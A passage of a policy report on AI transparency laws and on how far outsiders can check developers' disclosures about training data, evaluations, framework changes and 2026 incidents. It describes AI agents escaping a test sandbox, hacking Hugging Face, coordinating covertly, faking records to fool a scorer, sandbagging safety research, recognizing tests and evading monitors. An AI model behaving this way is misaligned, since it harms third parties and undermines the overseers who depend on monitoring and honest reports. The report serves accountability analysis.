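Other methods might avoid repeating any training. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe mathematical proofs that every training step used only data the developer had committed to beforehand, and sealed areas inside a chip that can certify which program ran there. They present both as directions for research, including work to make the cryptography faster. They warn that these methods depend on exact matches. If a developer changes one word in a document, its fingerprint no longer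 matches the original, even though the model learns practically the same thing from it.

### What companies said about their training data

AB 2013 has already tested what developers will disclose when nobody can easily check. Since January 2026, it has required companies that offer generative AI to post a summary of the data they used to train it. The summary must state, among other things, where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. Supporters hoped this would protect privacy and copyright, help people choose products, and reduce bias in the models.

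Shen and colleagues compared the early responses. OpenAI said in a short document that it used public data, data from partners, information from users and its own staff, and synthetic data. Google published a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, in which it acknowledged that the data might include copyrighted works and some personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item on the law's list. None of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect anyone's privacy or copyright.

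This was largely the result of how legislators wrote the law. The bill originally required "a description" of the datasets, but legislators changed that to "a high-level summary" after companies objected that they would lose trade secrets. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book learns almost nothing from a statement that the data may include copyrighted works. She would need to ask about that one book. People worried about bias would need to see at least a large random sample of the data, and even that wouldn't show whether the model is biased, because a developer can correct for unbalanced data during training.

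Shoppers don't gain much either. If every large company gives roughly the same vague answer, the answers can't help anyone choose between them.

The law also gives companies little reason to say more. It names no agency to enforce it, so the state would probably have to use its general unfair competition law, which caps fines at $2,500 per violation. Private citizens can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money. A detailed list of copyrighted books, however, could help the books' authors sue for far more. Under the reporting condition, even if detection were certain, a full report would be worthwhile for a company facing a single violation only if it cost $2,500 or less. A court might count many violations, but a company could still reasonably prefer that risk to a large copyright case.

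xAI, which makes the Grok models, tried to avoid reporting altogether by asking a federal court to block the law. It argued that the law forced companies to give up trade secrets and violated their freedom of speech, and that it was unclear from the law how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues partly agree with that last argument, but they would fix the problem by requiring more useful disclosures.

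The European Union imposes a similar duty, with much larger fines. In July 2025 the Commission issued a template for summaries of training data, which lets outsiders see when a company has skipped a question. But a company can still give false answers, and an overseer can't find them just by querying the model.

A model may have learned from a document without ever repeating it, so a failure to reproduce the text doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data. A word-for-word match doesn't prove that the text was included, either. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models reproduced passages that weren't in their training data by piecing together fragments from elsewhere. Food is much easier to test, yet 48% of the products the FDA sampled at random in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling.

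Data owners could collect their own evidence of what developers train on. A publisher might hide a unique made-up sentence in each of its online articles, then check whether a new model assigns a higher probability to those sentences than to similar ones the publisher never released. That would be good evidence that the developer used the articles, even if the developer's summary left them out. The method works only if the publisher plants the sentences before the developer copies the articles, and developers may learn to filter them out.

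## Can outsiders rely on what developers report about their evaluations?

Evaluations test what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Some reported results are easier to check than summaries of training data, because anyone with an account can test a model once its developer releases it. But readers see only the tests that the developer chose to describe, and some of the most important results concern models that the developer keeps for its own staff.

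### Choices a reader can't see

Developers publish most of their evaluation results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the cards for its GPT-6.2 models cover tests of whether the models get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles or take destructive actions. Some of the results are unflattering. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the cards, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting plainly that early tests showed the models getting worse at resisting attempts to trick them into answering dangerous requests.

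Some developers also use such results to support claims about overall risk. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its case about misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend) into eight claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

A test result depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at each of 100 dangerous tasks. Testers who give it one attempt per task will see about five successes. If they give it 10 independent attempts per task, it will complete about 40 of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A developer could truthfully report either figure, but if it wants to show that its model is harmless, it has a reason to stop after one attempt per task.

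Readers often learn that a test failed to draw out a model's full abilities only if the developer says so. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically. Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic described the model as "under-elicited" on this test, enough to undermine the company's confidence in the result.

The tested model may also differ from the released one, because developers keep training a model while they test it. To look for deliberate underperformance in Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts from a pool that included two partly trained versions as well as the final one. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it gave outside testers an early version that was better at AI research than the released model, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Those testers would, if anything, have overestimated the released model. When later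 training makes a model more capable, early tests underestimate it, which is the more dangerous error.

Finally, the developer may have run tests that it doesn't report, like the senders in the experiment by Farina and colleagues who showed only their most flattering evidence. California and New York don't require developers to register a test before running it, as sponsors of many clinical trials must, so outsiders don't know how many results are missing.

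### What outsiders can repeat

If a developer publishes its questions and scoring method, an outsider can run the same test on the released model. Release also produces evidence that the developer doesn't control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research.

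Outsiders cannot collect such evidence about an unreleased model without the developer's help. Anthropic's August report covers an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2.

Outsiders can't fully test even a released model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable refuses a question about a virus, an outsider can't tell whether the underlying model could have answered it.

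| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | The released model and the questions |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | The released model and similar requests |
| Abilities without safeguards | A version that the developer may not sell |
| Behavior of an unreleased model | Access granted by the developer |
| Quality of internal monitoring | The developer's records and systems |

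The scores that outsiders can repeat most easily also become less useful with age. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a model's score on a benchmark, or standard set of questions, as

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

A benchmark has high validity when its questions are about as hard as the best models can manage. Questions that all or none of the leading models can answer don't help to tell them apart. As models improve, fewer useful questions remain, and only experts, who are scarce, can write harder ones. Models overtook humans on SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, within 18 months of its introduction.

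This is a problem for any law that judges compliance by a score. Suppose developers must take extra precautions with a model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous abilities, and a model's true level is 54. If the random error is typically 2 points and follows a bell curve, the model has about a 2% chance of scoring below 50. If the benchmark's validity falls by half, the typical error doubles to 4 points, and that chance rises to about 16%.

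Bias is harder to fix because repeating the test doesn't remove it. For example, a model's score goes up if the test questions leak into its training data. A developer has good reason to look for a leak in a test of dangerous abilities, because the higher score makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The developer has much less reason to look when the test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, since a leak then makes the model look safer.

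### Promises that change between versions

In its safety framework, a developer explains which tests it will run and what it will do about the results. California can hold a large developer to these promises, but the developer can rewrite them. A reader who misses the change will compare the developer's conduct with a promise it no longer makes. An independent record of the promises is easy to keep, because anyone can save the old version.

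For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and each company's own account of its changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. A change counted as material if it affected what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction.

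The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts clearly identified 140 of these (36%). For another 134 (34%), they mentioned the commitment or the general kind of commitment, but not how it had changed. They didn't mention the remaining 118 (30%). xAI published no account for the other four revisions.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a nonbinding section. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these 230 changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

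Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, had set one threshold at a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. It replaced this promise with a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation and did not mention the change in any of the 12 items in its list of changes.

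Zhu's figures depend on many close judgments. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the repeat coding, so no second person checked Zhu's decisions. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but rarely about whether it had mentioned the change at all. The 30% figure for unmentioned changes is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure, which also includes partly announced changes. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the figures to 20% and 49%. Zhu doesn't claim that companies hid the changes on purpose, since the people who write these accounts may focus on the additions they worked on.

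California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code of practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can meet either requirement with a general explanation, so Zhu proposes making developers list every material change. This would take them little work, because a redline, which marks every edit to the old text, would be enough. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but it didn't publish one for its largest revision, which contained 86 material changes. Its account of that revision omitted 27 of them.

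### What METR learned from private evidence

Comparing two public documents doesn't show whether the company's conduct matches either of them. METR has been able to look beyond public documents. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's opinion of the August report, based on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its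 methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason the risk is low affects how long the conclusion will hold. Good safeguards may keep working with the next model, but if the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance ends when a more capable one arrives. A headline reporting that METR agreed with Anthropic would leave out this difference.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in the report was true. California's law allows some redactions, so the missing examples don't necessarily count as a legal omission.

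Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, which contradicted the impression left by a shorter company document. They had no way to find a problem that Anthropic had left out of both.

METR had access to much more information for its next assessment. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was probably responsible for much of the speedup. The speedup may not extend to messier work that is hard to grade, and METR's staff disagreed about some of the evidence.

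METR used this access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. But METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Private access can also reveal mistakes. METR found that Anthropic's February report, in its summary of a staff survey about what the model could do, counted one missing answer as a negative one. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. They found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an AI agent's actions from OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Testing a released model would not have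 revealed this flaw. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this.

A company may find its own errors while preparing for an outside review, much as some lobbyists corrected their filings after learning that the GAO would examine them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases where a model might have reached the internet. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records, and that the company noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR. One of the missed records contained an incident that Anthropic hadn't known about.

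### When the model suspects a test

Even a developer that reports everything it knows may be wrong about its model. An AI model can learn to recognize evaluations without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests. OpenAI says more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies and obstacles that seem designed to test them, so later models may recognize tests that earlier ones did not.

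A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. If it does, the test measures how the model behaves when it thinks someone is checking. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 900 of 1,000 test cases, it will misbehave in about 5 of the other 100. The developer will honestly report a failure rate of 0.5%, which is a tenth of the true rate. Running 10,000 cases would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

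Evaluations can also make models look worse than they are in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how someone might be evaluating them obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. This is some reason to trust evaluations more for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

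Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar weakness, because a model might deliberately do worse than it can. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic discusses this possibility in its August report and warns that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. METR (2026) had already raised the issue of test recognition when it reviewed a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that test recognition might weaken the evidence of good behavior. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI saw more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

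Underperformance can affect safety research too. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. The model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety tasks and 16% on the others, as Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behavior as misalignment in the real work where researchers first noticed it. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model was acting strategically, and suggested that it underperformed on tasks it judged dubious instead of refusing them openly. Whatever the cause, a developer that uses such a model to help build its safety tests could unknowingly end up with worse tests.

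A larger fine for false reports wouldn't help a developer report model behavior it hasn't detected, just as it wouldn't help a hospital report errors its staff never noticed. OpenAI tries to detect more by monitoring its models during real work and by replaying past conversations with new models. But its monitors can miss some behavior, and a model may notice that a replayed task is artificial.

### The case for redaction and judgment

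Developers have serious reasons for keeping some of this evidence private. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic said it made redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A detailed account of how one company automates research might help its rivals do the same, which would increase the risk METR was assessing. Test questions also need protection. Esposito and Zhang argue that revealing a benchmark's individual questions makes it less valid, while being open about its procedures makes it more valid.

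Evidence that would help a competitor may also be the evidence readers most need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public can read METR's main conclusions but has to take much of the reasoning on trust. Even if Anthropic had a good reason for every redaction, the remaining evidence could still mislead readers, as the public evidence about Anthropic's monitoring did. Only someone who has seen the full text can tell readers whether the redactions matter, and METR was free to do so in this case.

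Developers also want to use their own judgment about which tests to run and what the results mean. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the changes to the company's framework as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI points out that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. If a legislature had written a list of tests into law a few years ago, it might now be collecting scores on questions that every leading model can answer.

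But outsiders can't easily challenge a judgment when the developer hasn't said what would change it. Mowshowitz complained in his review of the Mythos 5.2 card that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result on its biology tests would have crossed the next threshold. Without such a standard, an outsider could repeat the test, get a worse result and still be unable to show that the company's decision was wrong.

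David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also thinks that specific rules and new laws aren't enough and companies need a better safety culture. He resigned because he thought the companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). His view is a reason to doubt that rules alone will work, but it gives outsiders little reason to rely more on the companies' judgment.

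Developers can choose their own tests and still report which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts they allowed, how many tests they ran and which commitments the company has changed. So although the need for flexibility is a good argument against fixing the tests in law, it doesn't justify leaving these facts out. A visiting evaluator could check most of them against the company's records.

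## What happened when AI systems caused incidents in 2026?

When an AI system breaks into another company's computers, it leaves evidence there that its developer doesn't control, so outsiders should find it easier to check incident reports than evaluation reports. In 2026 outsiders did uncover incidents that developers had missed or kept quiet about, but none of the best-known cases became public through the incident reports that California's new law requires.

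### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report every "critical safety incident". In AGORA's text of the law, most of the definition requires actual harm. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

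Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if the deception has harmed nobody. SB 53 makes an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception is sensible because researchers sometimes try to provoke deception. If they had to report every time they succeeded, the developers that tested most thoroughly would file the most reports and might test less.

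As written, the law's exception applies only to deception, so a developer that lost control of a model during an evaluation would still have to report it if someone was injured. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, as covering the kind of test in which OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't notice one has no deadline to meet. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only the developers' reports. The public can't read any of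 these reports, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymized totals once a year.

Amendments in 2025 narrowed the bill by limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold because it counts serious harm to property or the environment as a serious incident, with no billion-dollar minimum. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

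### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the models to an environment that was meant to have no open internet access. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Some of them escaped the environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

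Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and said it had told law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, The Record reported. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on July 19. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that it had come across the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and their matching records showed that they were investigating the same event.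 OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. By late May an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 they discovered that someone had taken administrator control of a piece of internal software. They fixed the flaws they had found, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet understand why the message board mattered.

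If SB 53 had covered all unauthorized internet access by a model, the 15-day reporting deadline would have depended on whether a company "discovers" an incident when one team sees it or only when its leaders understand it. If the 15 days had started on May 26, the report would have been due on June 10, a month before the break-in. If they had started with the alert on June 27, it would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack.

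According to the state, SB 53 didn't require a report of the hack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The hack involved two kinds of conduct that the law names as sources of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But it apparently injured nobody, and no one has reported losses close to $1 billion.

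The rule on deception leaves more room for argument. Some agents tried to hide their cheating on the test by faking parts of their own records. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scoring system, and it isn't obvious that this counts as deceiving the developer or that it materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials could consider the question here because the facts were public. Normally the developer considers it first, and officials don't hear about the incident if the developer decides it doesn't qualify.

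### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study what the agents had done. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Their report is good evidence of how the agents behaved in that period, but it can't show whether the company responded properly to what it knew.

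Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues improved on OpenAI's first account, from July, which said that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had used a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could trick the scoring system.

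The researchers also checked whether they had all the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. The researchers then drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They estimated from this sample that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This is like checking injury logs against insurance claims, except that OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the check couldn't reveal an event missing from both.

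The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in the future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

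Just as auditors in Gujarat had to please factories to get paid, these researchers need to stay on good terms with developers to get access. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, made this criticism to Nolan and called for dozens of properly independent investigators with as much time and access as they need. But no law required an outside investigation, so without OpenAI's invitation there would have been none at this stage.

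### How other incidents came to light

In September 2026 a group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had taken over a German programming wiki. The site had received about 20 edits in the decade before agents added roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents used the site to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behavior from human monitors. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history.

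About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to the company, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI staff had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported on it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone but didn't say when it had learned about the wiki.

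In late July, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face breach, which it called a "platform-level compromise". That statement could be accurate and still leave out the wiki, because anyone can edit a wiki without breaking into it. It gave readers no reason to ask about lesser incidents of a different kind.

The European Commission received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the report met the EU deadline. In the United States, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases. According to one of them, Pat Ryan, the company refused to answer.

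Other incidents became public when a developer announced them. A day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. In September it said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Anthropic and Meta have also announced break-ins by their own AI systems. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

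California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI told his office in a state inquiry that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had announced or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

| Incident | Who made it public | Evidence outside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face, before it knew who was responsible | Hugging Face's records |
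| Agents posting on a German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters | The wiki's edit history |
| Agents' activity on federal websites | OpenAI, after an internal review | Possibly the websites' logs |
| More than 80 losses of control | California's attorney general, citing OpenAI | None made public for most cases |

### What a count of incidents can show

OpenAI's figure of 80 cases does not show that it has more incidents than its competitors, because no comparable figure is public for any other developer. OpenAI gave the figure to an office that was investigating the company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the cases are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Another company might use a different definition.

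Even with one definition, the number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reports = incidents × share detected × share of those reported

Suppose one developer has 200 incidents, detects half of them and reports 80% of those it detects, which makes 80 reports. A second developer has 1,000 incidents, detects 10% and reports 20% of those, which makes 20 reports. The second developer has five times as many incidents but files a quarter as many reports. If it then doubled the share of incidents it detects, it would file 40 reports, even though its models' behavior had not changed.

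OpenAI probably detected a larger share of its incidents in 2026 than before, because it reviewed millions of records of its models' past work after the Hugging Face breach. A fair comparison between developers would also have to account for how much each one uses its agents, since a company that runs ten times as many tests has more opportunities for something to go wrong. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, but that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others might have had them too. Meta later announced some of its own.

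A developer may be silent because it doesn't know what its system has done. OpenAI didn't link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the break-in ended. Until then, no penalty for silence could have made the company report the attack.

NPR reported that OpenAI later admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. When OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity, it found that agents had also used exposed credentials to get into a few accounts on other services during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners, who might otherwise never have found out.

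### What silence costs a developer

A developer that knows about an incident benefits from reporting it only if the cost of reporting, R, is no more than the probability of being fined for not reporting, p, times the fine, S (R ≤ p × S). With a 20% chance of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, reporting is worthwhile only if it costs $200,000 or less.

SB 53 keeps R down by making the reports confidential. But the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other state agencies, the legislature or the federal government, and an investigation could easily cost a company more than $1 million. Repairs don't belong in R if the company would make them anyway. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI shut down a family of research models and rebuilt part of its computing systems, and it might have done much of that even if nobody outside the company had known.

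Besides the fine, a company that hides an incident risks lawsuits under other laws, and worse publicity if someone exposes it. These risks may do more than SB 53's fine to encourage honest reporting of a serious incident. SB 53 imposes no penalty for failing to report an incident outside the law's definition, such as the Hugging Face breach.

The EU's maximum fine is higher than California's. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a 1% chance of the full fine would cost $3 million on average in the EU, compared with $10,000 in California.

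The probability of detection also varies by incident. It was close to 100% for the Hugging Face breach, since the victim had already announced the attack and was looking for the attacker. When agents misbehave only inside the developer's own systems, outsiders may have to rely on employees to tell them. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect employees who talk to reporters, and part of the wiki story came out that way.

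### California's lawsuit and the European inquiry

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on older, broader laws instead of SB 53. Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state calls the Hugging Face incident "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment. The state also alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices.

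The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's testing and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. The court would have to find 200 violations by each entity for these penalties to total $1 million, the maximum SB 53 allows for a single violation.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the claims.

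The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered the office's detailed questions. If so, the state knows roughly how many times OpenAI lost control of its agents but not what happened in most cases.

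Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, including one that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Coors had a similar experience after disclosing its emissions in Colorado. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. But if disclosure protected a company from lawsuits altogether, the company could avoid responsibility for harming others by being the first to announce the harm.

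By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the broader European definition of an incident would be of little use for models that a developer is still testing.

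### Should the law cover more incidents?

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some reporting threshold is reasonable, because large companies deal with attempted intrusions and minor security failures all the time, and a small office could miss serious incidents if it had to read about every minor one.

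It is a weaker defense of the present threshold. The breach was a warning about exactly the conduct legislators feared, but the state had no right to a report because the damage was too small. NASA collects pilots' reports of near misses because these reports can reveal a hazard before anyone dies. Officials could also manage to read eighty reports from one developer.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but now say that SB 53 should be stronger. OpenAI has argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents. On September 16 it published its own, promising to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. The promise doesn't bind other developers, and OpenAI can change it at any time.

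Two days later, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16. The agencies were to consider how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like those of the summer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

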